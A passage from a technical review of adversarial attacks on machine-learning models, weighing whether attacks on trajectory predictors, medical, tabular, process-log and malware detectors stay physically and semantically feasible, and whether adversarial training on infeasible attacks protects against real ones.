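The model then computes each new position from the speed and heading. Raising the acceleration by 1 m/s² for a single step of 0.1 seconds makes the car 0.1 m/s faster at every later step, so after another second it is 0.1 metres further along. This means the attack can't change one point without changing the path after it. The attack could alter the acceleration at each step by at most 2 m/s² and had to keep the radius of every turn at 5 metres or more.

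Even when an altered past is feasible, the original future may no longer be reachable from it. For example, an attack may alter a car's approach to a left turn so much that the car can no longer make the turn. A model that predicts the car will go straight is then right, but a test that compares this prediction with the original left turn counts it as an error. Schumann and colleagues therefore also altered the car's future path, keeping it drivable from the altered past and close to the original manoeuvre.

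They attacked a prediction model called Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator. The model saw 1.2 seconds of movement and predicted the next 1.2. The attacks could move the car by up to 0.9 metres. These are the results for attacks that tried to maximise the average prediction error:

| What the attack changed | Average prediction error | Largest shift in the past path | Average acceleration |
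|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | – | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 0.770 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Positions, with limits taken from the data | 3.073 m | 0.714 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Controls | 1.030 m | 0.841 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Controls, with the future path constrained | 0.250 m | 0.150 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The position attack also needed turns with a radius under 5 centimetres. Limits taken from the data barely helped, probably because the dataset includes several collisions, whose extreme accelerations made the limits very loose.

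The last row overstates how safe the model is. Under the same constraints, an attack designed to maximise only the final error produced an average error of 0.581 metres, more than twice the 0.250 metres produced by the attack designed to maximise the average. The search for the highest average error evidently missed much stronger feasible attacks.

In another test, the attacker's car turned into the path of the self-driving car while the model predicted no collision. Feasibility made almost no difference to the collision rate, which was 73.6% when the attack changed positions and 72.3% when it changed controls. Changing controls shifted the observed path by at most 7.4 centimetres on average. But a car with nearly the same past could go on to make a normal turn or crash deliberately, so some of these failures may be unavoidable for any prediction model.

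A follow-up, *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026), shows that feasible attacks can also be severe. On recordings from German roundabouts, attacks limited to 0.25 metres raised Trajectron++'s average error from 0.116 to 4.989 metres, while the error of another model, ADAPT, rose only from 0.537 to 0.655 metres. The attacks reversed the two models' ranking on these recordings, but on the simulator data Trajectron++ was more accurate both before and after the attack.

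The follow-up also tested randomised smoothing as a defence, averaging predictions over 20 noisy copies of the past path. Adding the noise to the controls gives copies that look more like real driving than adding it to the positions, which makes them undrivable. On the roundabouts, with the lowest noise level in both training and testing, Trajectron++'s error under the 0.25-metre attack fell to 1.171 metres with position noise and 0.487 metres with control noise. But without an attack, control noise raised the error from 0.116 to 0.376 metres.

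Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *DTP-Attack* that an attack doesn't need a vehicle model, because rigid physical limits trap the search and describe real vehicles poorly. Their attack starts from an altered path that already misleads the prediction model, then moves that path as close as possible to the original. On two datasets of real traffic, it made the prediction model choose a specific wrong manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of cases, with changes below 0.45 metres. An attack aimed at reducing accuracy multiplied prediction errors by 1.9 to 4.2.

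Closeness to the original path is a weak guarantee that a path is drivable when positions are recorded often. The shift of 0.1 metres that implied an acceleration of 20 m/s² at ten records per second implies only 0.8 m/s² at two records per second. Li and colleagues could support their claim that the paths stay drivable by reporting the accelerations and turning radii those paths require.

### Sensor readings with two values at once

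Forecasting models usually read a time series through a sliding window. With a window of three readings, the model receives readings 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, then 3 to 5, so the third reading appears three times. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that ordinary attacks treat each window separately. An attack might raise the third reading in one window and lower it in the next. Each window could be realistic on its own, but no sensor log could contain both values for the same reading.

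Su and colleagues allow one change per timestamp and use it in every window that contains that reading. To choose the change, the attack adds up the gradients from all those windows. They report that it outperformed earlier attacks under this rule on three datasets and four forecasting models. However, some of the windows also contain later readings, which an attacker would have to guess when altering a live feed rather than a stored history.

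A change shared across windows can still fool a model on real equipment data. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) describes an attack on a model that classifies beam-loss sensor data. Changing one stretch of the signal flipped the model's classification as the window passed over it. The test used one trace, so it shows that such an attack is possible but doesn't establish a success rate.

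### Patient records

Clinical rules are much less complete than the rules of chess. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) describes an attack on an app that predicts blood glucose. The attacker wants the app to predict high glucose in a patient whose level is normal or low, which could lead to an unnecessary dose of insulin. The attack kept altered readings between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 after a meal. The upper limit was the highest value in the dataset. These ranges don't limit how fast glucose can change, so on their own they would allow a reading of 499 immediately after a genuine reading of 90.

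*ROAST* (2026) assumes a more careful attacker, who also reads the patient's other data and keeps an altered heart rate consistent with blood pressure. An attacker may not need to invent a reading. *ConformalShift* (2026) changes the order of events, within a limit, to attack a heart monitor that adjusts itself using delayed feedback. A check on individual values would miss this, so the tester needs to know which orders and delays the real system could produce.

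*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) has the most detailed clinical rules. The target system chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. Liu wrote 247 rules covering ranges, correlations and conditions, and used a solver to repair answers that broke them. 97.6% of the altered records were plausible by these rules. Attack success ranged from 33.08% for a one-step gradient attack to 64.70% for AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Without a matching result for unconstrained attacks, these figures can't show how much the rules reduced success.

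Some of the rules would reject real patients. One caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for anyone under 60, although many people in that group have higher readings. Another requires everyone with diabetes to have clearly raised glucose, which excludes patients whose treatment is working. The correlation rules can't be checked against one person's answers, because a correlation describes a group of patients.

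The order of the questions also matters because the system uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next. Liu's one-step attack changes the answers but keeps the list of questions already asked, even though a different first answer might have led the system to ask a different second question. To check that an altered interview is reachable, a tester would have to rerun it from the first changed answer and see whether the system still asks the same questions.

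## Does staying close to the training data make an attack realistic?

Rules for patient records and business processes are hard to write and rarely complete. Many researchers therefore fit a statistical model to the training data and require altered inputs to resemble that data. Of the 53 studies in the 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 13 use a learned model, usually a generative one, to keep related fields consistent. This approach tests only whether an input is plausible, but researchers often treat the result as evidence that the input is feasible too.

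### Density limits

Let p(x) be the density of natural data at x, which is high where records are common and low where they are rare. A density-limited attack looks for the x′ that maximises

ℓ(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and p(x′) ≥ τ,

where ℓ is the model's loss and τ is a threshold the tester chooses. Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate it or use a substitute. A common substitute is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the data,

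d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ),

where μ is the average record and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each field varies and how the fields vary together. If the data follow a normal distribution, limiting this distance is equivalent to limiting density. With two fields, 95% of records then lie within 2.45 of the centre.

Suppose loan amounts have a standard deviation of 8,000, instalments have a standard deviation of 250, and the correlation between them is 0.95. Lowering only the instalment of an average loan by one standard deviation gives a distance of 3.20, so the record exceeds the limit. Lowering both the amount and the instalment by one standard deviation gives a distance of only 1.01. The limit therefore excludes large violations of the usual relation between amount and instalment.

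The distance limit misses small violations. Cutting the instalment on the 10,000 loan from 332.14 to 300 moves the record by only 0.41, so the impossible loan passes unless the original was already near the limit. The limit also rejects some real loans. If the amount and the instalment are both three standard deviations above average, the distance is 3.04, even if the instalment is exactly what the formula requires.

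For text, the usual equivalent is a limit on perplexity. If a language model gives each word wᵢ the probability q(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), the perplexity of n words is

exp( −(1/n) Σ log q(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ).

A text in which every word has a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. If an attack replaces one word with a word of probability 1/1,000, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity of a four-word text rises to 31.6. The perplexity of a 100-word text rises only to 10.5. Because perplexity averages over all the words, a limit on it can miss a single strange word in a long text.

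Limits on a whole batch of records are weaker still. The 2025 review describes an attack by Ju and colleagues that is meant to preserve the data distribution, partly by controlling skewness and kurtosis, which measure its shape. If an attacker shuffled the instalments among the loans, every column would keep the same skewness and kurtosis, but nearly every loan would break the instalment formula.

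### Four measures of closeness

*TabAttackBench* uses four measures of how noticeable an attack is. Proximity is the distance between the original and the altered record, and sparsity is the number of changed fields. Sensitivity divides each change by the field's standard deviation and adds up the results, so a change counts for more in a field that normally varies little. Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance to count outliers.

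The table shows these measures for two of the earlier changes to the 10,000 loan, calculated with the standard deviations and correlation above. Proximity is the L2 distance after rescaling, and the table reports deviation as the distance itself.

| Change | Proximity | Sparsity | Sensitivity | Deviation | Obeys the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment cut to 300 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.41 | No |
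| Loan cut to 9,032.25, instalment to 300 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.13 | Yes |

Lower values are supposed to be better, and the impossible loan has the lower value on three of the four measures. The real loan has the lower deviation because that measure accounts for the correlation, but both deviations are far below the outlier threshold of 2.45.

The benchmark describes deviation as distance from the data distribution, but its printed formula measures distance from the original record. A record that starts 2 units from the centre and moves 2 units further out ends up 4 units away, well past the threshold. The formula gives a distance of only 2, so the record doesn't count as an outlier.

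### Searching a VAE's latent space

Other methods try to learn the data manifold, the lower-dimensional region near which natural data are assumed to lie. For example, a loan's amount, rate and term determine its instalment, so real loans described by these four numbers lie on a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space. If a model learned that surface exactly, any adversarial example that stayed on it would have a correct instalment.

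A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns an approximation. Its encoder E is a neural network that compresses a record into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and its decoder D is a second network that turns a code back into a record. Training penalises differences between the original and the rebuilt record. It also keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that nearby codes usually decode to similar records.

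An attacker can use a VAE in two ways. In projection, the attacker first alters a record and then replaces the result x′ with D(E(x′)). In a latent search, the attacker starts from the original's code z = E(x) and looks for a small change δ to the code that makes the decoded record fool the classifier. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, choose the δ that minimises

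‖δ‖² + λ · max( f_y(x̃) − max_{i≠y} f_i(x̃) + κ, 0 ), with x̃ = D(z + δ).

Here f_i(x̃) is the classifier's score for class i and y is the correct class. The second term is positive while the correct class is ahead and becomes zero once another class leads by at least κ. The weight λ sets how much fooling the classifier matters compared with keeping δ small. The search follows the gradient through the classifier and the decoder for up to 300 steps.

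He and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets. They also report an in-distribution success rate, which is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of altered records that are not outliers. These are the results for a standard neural network:

| Dataset | PGD: success | Outliers | In-distribution success | Latent search: success | Outliers | In-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
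| Census income | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | 96.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| German credit | 89.5% | 21.3% | 70.4% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity prices | 62.6% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 77.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 85.4% | 0.5% | 85.0% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 85.8% |
| Forest cover | 95.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 56.7% |

On the phishing and forest data, every record that PGD produced was an outlier, while most of those from the latent search were not. On the German credit data, however, the VAE had only 1,000 records to learn from and rebuilt categories correctly 74% of the time. A tester who used only the latent search there would have concluded that the network was hard to fool, although PGD had an in-distribution success rate of 70.4%.

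Working in latent space doesn't by itself keep records typical, because a decoder turns any code into a record, even a code far from those of all the training records. For comparison, He and colleagues ran PGD on the latent codes, adapting an image method from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019). On the census data, 79.4% of the resulting records were outliers, slightly more than with ordinary PGD.

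The outlier test favours the latent search because it evaluates records in the latent space of the same VAE that the search uses to generate its own. The test may also be too lenient, because the printed formula compares a distance with the 95% threshold for a squared distance. For the census, phishing and forest data, which have 16 latent dimensions, this makes the limit 26.3 instead of 5.1.

Multiplying the two percentages can also mislead. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 records and produces 50 outliers, the product is 25%. But if the 50 successes are the 50 outliers, the true in-distribution success rate is zero.

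None of these tests checks explicit rules, and the decoder can break rules even without an attack. On the forest data, the VAE's reconstructions explained about 97% of the variance in the numeric fields. If a VAE reconstructed instalments equally well, and their standard deviation was 250, the typical error would be about 43, which is more than the 32.14 by which the impossible loan breaks the formula.

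It is also hard to restrict latent attacks to changes the attacker could make. One latent number usually affects several fields, and on the census data the attack changed an average of 4.7 of the 12 fields. He and colleagues tried three ways to make it change fewer, with little success. Their published procedure has no mask for fields the attacker can't control, so a successful attack might depend on changing a person's age.

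### Eight attacks on event logs

Latent attacks are attractive for business processes because few organisations have a complete list of the allowed sequences of events. In *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders*, Stevens, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024) attacked models that predict the outcome of an unfinished case, such as whether a bank will approve a loan. They used eleven event logs: three versions of a log of Dutch loan applications (BPIC2012), five municipal logs of building permits (BPIC2015), and three versions of a hospital log of sepsis patients. The models were logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost and an LSTM (a neural network for sequences).

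Three of the attacks replace activities directly, one in the last event, one in three events and one in all events. The three-event attack puts an activity only in positions where it already appears in the log. This can still produce an impossible history. Suppose some applications have document verification third and a credit check fourth, and others have them the other way round. Changing only the third event in one of the first group to a credit check leaves two credit checks and no verification.

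Three more attacks make the same changes and then project the result through a VAE trained on histories with the same outcome as the original. The seventh, latent sampling, encodes the original history, samples a code from the encoder's distribution for that history, and decodes it. The eighth, gradient steps, searches the latent space using the classifier's gradients, so it is possible only for the LSTM.

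The table gives average success rates over all logs, then results for the loan logs, whose original histories averaged 31 events. An edit is an inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped event.

| Attack | Success, all logs | Success, loan logs | Edits, loan logs | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last event | 12.17% | 14% | 1.0 | 31 |
| Three events | 13.83% | 12% | 3.0 | 31 |
| All events | 38.05% | 41% | 29.4 | 31 |
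| Gradient steps | 33.17% | 53% | 16.0 | 35 |
| Last event, projected | 45% | 66% | 31.1 | 39 |
| Three events, projected | 50.08% | 66% | 31.1 | 39 |
| All events, projected | 49.04% | 66% | 31.1 | 39 |
| Latent sampling | 50.17% | 66% | 31.1 | 39 |

Stevens and colleagues conclude that projected and latent attacks are effective without specialist knowledge of the process. But the loan results suggest that most of the attacks' effect came from the decoder. The outcome was the same whether the attacker had first changed one event, three events or all of them, or had used latent sampling, which changes no event beforehand.

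The decoder rewrote almost the entire history. Two sequences of 31 and 39 events can differ by at most 39 edits, and these differed by about 31, sharing only the first four events on average. Yet the latent distances were tiny, around 0.02. Closeness in latent space is therefore a poor measure of how much of a history has changed.

Except for gradient steps, the published algorithm doesn't use the target model to guide the search. It generates candidates, picks the one whose code is closest to the original's, and only then checks the model's prediction. The success rates of these seven attacks are therefore more like those of a random-noise baseline than those of a worst-case search.

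A simple control would separate the effect of the decoder from that of the attack. The tester would encode and decode the unaltered histories and count how many predictions change. If 64% of the loan predictions changed, the projected attacks would have added only two percentage points. Stevens and colleagues don't report such a control, so it's unclear how much of the 66% came from the attacks. The initial change did matter on the sepsis logs, where projected attacks succeeded 33% of the time after changing the last event and 46% after changing every event.

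They also didn't measure whether the altered histories obey the rules of the process. They argue that the histories should, because the VAE learned from real ones. They use formal rules about the order of events only to assign outcomes to the original cases. In the building-permit logs, for example, the outcome depends on whether the activity "retrieve missing data" follows "send confirmation receipt". An attack that inserts or deletes one of these activities could change the correct outcome, so a model that then changes its prediction might be right.

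### How often generative models break hard rules

In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that up to 99% of the records from generative models can violate feasibility rules. The figure comes from *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024), in which Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained five generative models on six datasets and counted how many generated records broke at least one known rule. Their highest rate was in fact 100%, for the WGAN model on the Lending Club loans.

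TVAE, a VAE for tables, generated records that broke rules at widely varying rates: 3.0% for phishing, 3.9% for loans, 55.5% for home-equity credit and 99.9% for intensive care. One intensive-care rule was that a patient's maximum haemoglobin level can't be below the minimum. The loan figure is probably too low, because the study considered only linear inequalities and so didn't count violations of the instalment formula, which isn't linear.

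A follow-up, *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025), allowed more complex rules. Every record that two of its models generated for a dataset of houses broke at least one rule. WGAN's violation rate on the loan dataset was 47.5%, less than half the earlier figure. A tester therefore can't assume that a violation rate measured for one trained model and one set of rules applies to another.

In both studies the models generated new records freely and weren't used to fool a classifier. *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) turned four generative models into attacks on three neural networks, using four datasets. An attack succeeded only if the altered record changed the prediction, obeyed the rules and stayed within a distance limit. The paper gives this limit as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another.

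The attack based on TVAE succeeded on 0% to 18% of records. Its success rate was lower than the network's error rate on unaltered data in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. The attack produced few valid records that met the other conditions, so its low success rates aren't evidence that the networks were robust.

The researchers then added a repair layer, which works through the fields in a fixed order and moves each value into the range the rules allow. If a generator gives a maximum haemoglobin level of 11 and a minimum of 13, the layer can keep the maximum and lower the minimum to 11. Repair raised the WGAN attack's success rate on one home-equity credit network from 31% to 93%. MoEvA2, the evolutionary attack that uses explicit rules, reached 99% on the same network and had the highest success rate in 9 of the 12 combinations.

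### Attackers who don't resemble typical customers

Even a perfect model of the data would describe what people usually do, and an attacker may do something else. In the CCFD card data, frauds make up 0.17% of payments. A threshold that excludes the least likely 1% of payments could exclude every fraud before the attack has changed anything. Such a threshold may also exclude the inputs on which the model under attack is most likely to fail, since its training data contains few examples like them.

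Some researchers reject the general requirement that attacks stay close to the data. Kireev and colleagues prefer to limit attacks by cost. According to the 2025 review, Gressel and colleagues argue that testers should judge plausibility on the original object instead of its features. A phishing page can have very unusual features and still look normal to a visitor, while a page with ordinary feature values can contain text that makes no sense.

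The 11 studies in the review that consider plausibility define it differently. One measures the distance to the nearest training record, while others allow larger changes in fields that experts consider unimportant. Two only round integer fields to whole numbers and keep values within range, which enforces feasibility rather than plausibility.

### When a detector or reviewer is watching

Closeness to normal data matters if someone looks for unusual inputs and acts on them. A bank may send strange payments to an anomaly detector or a fraud analyst, and an attacker then has to get past both the classifier and the check. If a(x′) is the detector's anomaly score and t is the level that triggers an alarm, the attacker needs a feasible x′ with

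f(x′) ≠ y and a(x′) ≤ t.

The constraint now represents a real part of the system, so the tester should use the same detector and threshold as the bank. The tester should still check the feasibility rules separately.

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a separate detector for each class and, after an attack, using the one for the class the model now predicts. A slightly altered fraudulent payment may look normal among all payments, or among fraudulent ones, but odd among the legitimate payments it is supposed to resemble.

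The tests used two kinds of detector. An autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs records, flags those with a reconstruction error more than two standard deviations above the average for their class. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags records that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. Each flagged less than 5% of unaltered records.

The experiments tested seven attacks on four tree-based models, using data about hateful Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video transmissions. On the Twitter data, the Boundary attack fooled the models every time, but the isolation forest flagged all of the altered records. Another attack trained a substitute model and changed the fields that had high importance in a random forest. It fooled the target models on 70.9% to 85.7% of records, and the isolation forest flagged at most 20% of the successful ones, so at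 least 56% of all attacked records got past both the model and the detector. A test without a detector would rank Boundary first, even though none of its altered records got past this one.

On the video data, neither detector caught more than about a quarter of the Boundary attacks, and both missed nearly all of the attacks made with substitute models. The detection rates on the Twitter data may therefore not hold on other data. The attacks also weren't designed to evade these detectors, but an attacker who knew about the detectors might try to evade them.

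Itzhakev and colleagues also looked for unusual behaviour inside the target model using SHAP values, which estimate how much each field contributed to a prediction. They flagged a record if any SHAP value lay outside the range for training records of the predicted class. In one test on the video data, this flagged 90.3% of altered records that the other detectors almost never caught.

This check could produce many false alarms. In a class with 400 different training records, a new genuine record has about a 0.5% chance of falling outside the range for a given field. Across the 115 fields of the Twitter data, more than 40% of genuine records would fall outside at least one range if the fields were independent. The fields aren't independent, so the real rate may be lower, but a tester would need to measure it on new records.

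Itzhakev and colleagues also removed outliers from the data before training and testing. A deployed detector would have to classify those unusual but genuine cases, so its false-alarm rate could be higher than in the experiments.

False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. A 95% outlier threshold flags about 5% of ordinary records, so a bank that processes a million payments a day would get about 50,000 false alarms. If its analysts can review only 1,000, the bank has to raise the threshold until the detector flags about 0.1% of payments. An attacker can then make payments that the 95% threshold would have flagged, and a test of the bank's system has to include them.

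## Does training on infeasible attacks protect against feasible ones?

Besides adding a detector, a developer can harden the model itself with adversarial training, which puts attacked inputs into the training data with their correct labels. The developer looks for model parameters θ that solve

min_θ E[ max L(θ, x′, y) ], with the maximum over x′ in Δ(x),

where E is the average over training records and Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the training attack may use. If Δ(x) is the whole L_p ball, most of the altered records may be infeasible. Restricting Δ(x) to feasible records takes more work. Infeasible attacks would therefore be valuable to a defender if training on them also stopped real attacks, even if the scores they produce are wrong.

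Training on infeasible attacks can give some protection against feasible ones, because a model that classifies every point in the ball correctly also classifies the feasible points there correctly. But adversarial training rarely achieves this, and real attackers can leave the ball. Training can also improve the score without making real attacks harder. In the earlier example of an income stored in two columns, training with a budget of 0.12 would favour the model that averages the columns over the model that uses only one. The unconstrained attack would then fail, but a feasible attack on either model requires the same change, a distance of 0.141.

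Researchers therefore have to settle the question by experiment. They train one copy of a model on the infeasible attack and another on a feasible attack, then run the feasible attack on both. The infeasible attack is a good proxy if both copies resist it about equally well.

### Four detectors of malicious PDFs

Tong and colleagues ran this experiment on four detectors of malicious PDF files. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, examine a file's structure. SL2013 has 6,087 features and Hidost has 961, and each feature records whether the file contains a particular path through its tree of objects, such as the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords appear. PDFRate-R uses the numerical values of these features, while PDFRate-B records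 only whether each value is zero.

The feasible attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a real PDF. It breeds up to 20 generations of 48 variants, using the detector's score as a guide. It also opens each variant in a sandbox, an isolated system that checks whether the file still behaves maliciously. The proxy attack skips the file and changes the features directly, looking for the x that minimises

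f(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖²,

where f is the detector's maliciousness score, x_M is the original feature vector and λ sets the penalty for large changes.

With each attack, the researchers altered malicious training files, added the results to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. They then ran EvadeML on 100 new malicious files, and the table gives the share that the detector still caught. The last column is for a modified proxy that freezes certain features.

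| Detector | No hardening | Hardened on EvadeML | Hardened on the proxy | Proxy with frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate-R (content) | 2% | 96% | 100% | – |
| PDFRate-B (content) | 100% | No training needed | 100% | 100% |

Training on the proxy made the structure-based detectors much harder to evade, but EvadeML still got 38 of the 100 files past SL2013 and 30 past Hidost, compared with 4 and 2 after training on EvadeML itself. Training on the proxy also made Hidost worse at catching ordinary malware when the permitted false alarm rate was below 1%.

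Tong and colleagues conclude that training on infeasible attacks protects content-based detectors against feasible ones. Their evidence comes only from PDFRate-R, because PDFRate-B already caught every file before hardening. Hardening gave PDFRate-R a perfect robustness score, but it also made the detector miss many more malicious files at low false-alarm rates.

*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) found a similar gap for Drebin, an Android malware detector. When attackers altered an app's code, detectors retrained on feature-space attacks trailed those retrained on real modified apps by 7% to 11%. When attackers altered the app's permission requests, the gap was more than 30%.

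### Conserved features

The proxy can change any feature, including those the malicious code needs. If it deletes the script that carries out the attack, the resulting PDF may be feasible but is harmless. Training on that PDF then teaches the detector to label a harmless file as malicious.

Tong and colleagues therefore looked for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change on their own without disabling the malicious behaviour. Their procedure works on real files:

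1. Delete one object from a malicious PDF and run the file in the sandbox. If the file is still malicious, the corresponding feature is not conserved.
2. If the malicious behaviour has stopped, put an object from a harmless PDF in the same place and run the file again. If the behaviour is still missing, count the feature as conserved for this file.
3. Repeat this for other malicious files and pool the results. Drop a feature if the files in which it is not conserved outnumber those in which it is by at least three to one.

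The procedure also tracks dependent features, since deleting an object can remove every path that runs through it. It found eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Most concern JavaScript, but some, such as the path to the document's pages, are also common in harmless files.

An ordinary statistical method for choosing useful features would have missed most of SL2013's eight conserved features. When set to select eight features, it chose only three conserved ones, and it had to keep 510 features before it included all the conserved ones. A feature can separate malicious from harmless files well just because attackers are careless. For instance, many malicious PDFs name no author, but an attacker can easily add one.

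The modified proxy freezes the conserved features, which raised SL2013's result from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. It can still combine the other 6,079 SL2013 features in ways that may be impossible in any PDF, so freezing did not make its examples feasible. Freezing mainly stopped the proxy from removing what made the file malicious. Preserving the label seems to have mattered more here than satisfying every feasibility rule.

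However, the results depend on which features are frozen. Freezing only those that involve JavaScript, as an expert might have done, gave 100% on SL2013 but 53% on Hidost, which is worse than freezing nothing. The results in the table may also favour conserved features slightly, because the same sandbox was used to identify the features and to check EvadeML's files.

### Training on one feasible attack

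Tong and colleagues also ran a stronger test, using five attacks that were not used in training. Detectors hardened on EvadeML often failed. Against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, these detectors caught 0% of files in most cases, while detectors hardened on the proxy with conserved features caught 100%. Tong and colleagues did not build actual PDFs for MalGAN, but they treated the attack as feasible because an attacker can usually add objects to a file without breaking it.

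Another attack rewrote keywords such as "JavaScript" as hexadecimal codes, which PDF readers decode but PDFRate's feature extractor missed. PDFRate-R caught only 30% of these files after hardening on EvadeML, but 100% after hardening on the proxy. A version of PDFRate-B that used only the four conserved features caught none, because the attack hid those features. The full PDFRate-B, hardened with those features frozen, caught 98%.

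EvadeML training used variants of only 40 malicious files, which may be one reason it generalised badly. The proxy can alter features in combinations that EvadeML never tries, so it may prepare a detector for a wider range of attacks. However, no training attack can make a detector use information it never receives. One of the five attacks hid its script at paths too rare for SL2013 and Hidost to use as features.

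In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) found the same fragility in seven Android malware detectors. They compared two attacks that add pieces of code from harmless apps to malware. APG picks the pieces greedily, while REPLICANT learns a strategy by trial and error. After the detectors were trained on APG for 15 rounds, APG still succeeded 35.6% of the time and REPLICANT 62.4%. Training on REPLICANT cut these rates to 16.3% for APG and 9.9% for REPLICANT.

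Both attacks had the same pieces of code available, so the difference came from how they searched. McFadden and colleagues attribute it to APG's lack of variety. APG keeps returning to a small set of changes, so detectors trained on it learn to resist little else. Training on a more varied attack also gives limited protection if the attack draws on a fixed set of changes. In another test, they trained the detectors on REPLICANT with only half of the pieces. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it had the same half, and 91.3% when it had all of them.

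Training on a feasible attack can therefore leave a model vulnerable to some feasible attacks, just as training on an infeasible one can. To compare the two fairly, researchers need to test both copies of the model on at least one feasible attack that neither saw in training.

### Botnets, text and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared training on infeasible attacks with training on feasible ones in three domains. For botnet traffic, they trained a neural network on PGD or on FENCE, which recalculates dependent fields. For text, they used DeepWordBug, which misspells words, or TextFooler, which replaces words with supposed synonyms, and tested the models on another synonym attack, PWWS. For Windows malware, they used PGD or AIMED, which modifies real program files and checks in a sandbox that they still work.

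| Data and test attack | No hardening | "Unrealistic" training | "Realistic" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| AG News articles, PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
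| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

The botnet results are the best evidence for training on infeasible attacks. None of the PGD records satisfied the feasibility rules, yet training on them stopped every FENCE attack. It also reduced performance on ordinary traffic less than FENCE training did. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured this performance with ROC AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random botnet record above a random normal one. On Virut, ROC AUC fell from 79.96% to 78.75% after PGD training and to 71.91% after FENCE training.

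The 100% is less reassuring for two reasons. First, ROC AUC depends only on how the detector ranks traffic, so it can't rule out a large rise in false alarms. Second, PGD and FENCE both follow the network's gradients, so a detector that withstands FENCE might still fail against a different kind of search. In the tests of CAA, an evolutionary search defeated a botnet detector that gradient attacks had never fooled.

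The text experiment compares two feasible kinds of change, so it doesn't really test infeasible inputs. DeepWordBug turned "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", which anyone could type. The researchers called such changes unrealistic because a proofreading tool removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successes, compared with 7.31% of TextFooler's. They did not have people check the meaning in this experiment, and TextFooler had already failed such checks by Morris and colleagues. Neither attack is a reliable model of a careful human writer.

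The protection from training on misspellings partly carried over to other attacks. Against PWWS, training on misspellings gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler gave. Against TextFooler, the share was 12% to 31%, but the models trained on TextFooler had already seen that attack.

For malware, PGD training improved accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points, or about six of the roughly 1,000 files attacked. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained on MoEvA2, the evolutionary attack, with and without feasibility rules. All of the constrained examples satisfied the rules, compared with 2% of the unconstrained ones, but the constrained examples still did not resemble working malware. Accuracy against AIMED was 75.75% with the rules and 75.35% without them, both slightly lower than with no hardening.

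PGD training was also at a disadvantage because the malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradients. The PGD examples were instead generated on a substitute neural network, and some may never have fooled the forest. AIMED training had the advantage of being tested against AIMED itself, so its 95.24% may not hold for other ways of modifying a program.

### Direction, size and features changed

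Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by how closely the proxy's changes resemble those of the feasible attack. They compare directions with cosine similarity, where 1 again means the same direction. They compare sizes with a ratio they call aggressiveness,

D(x, x′) / D(x, x_near),

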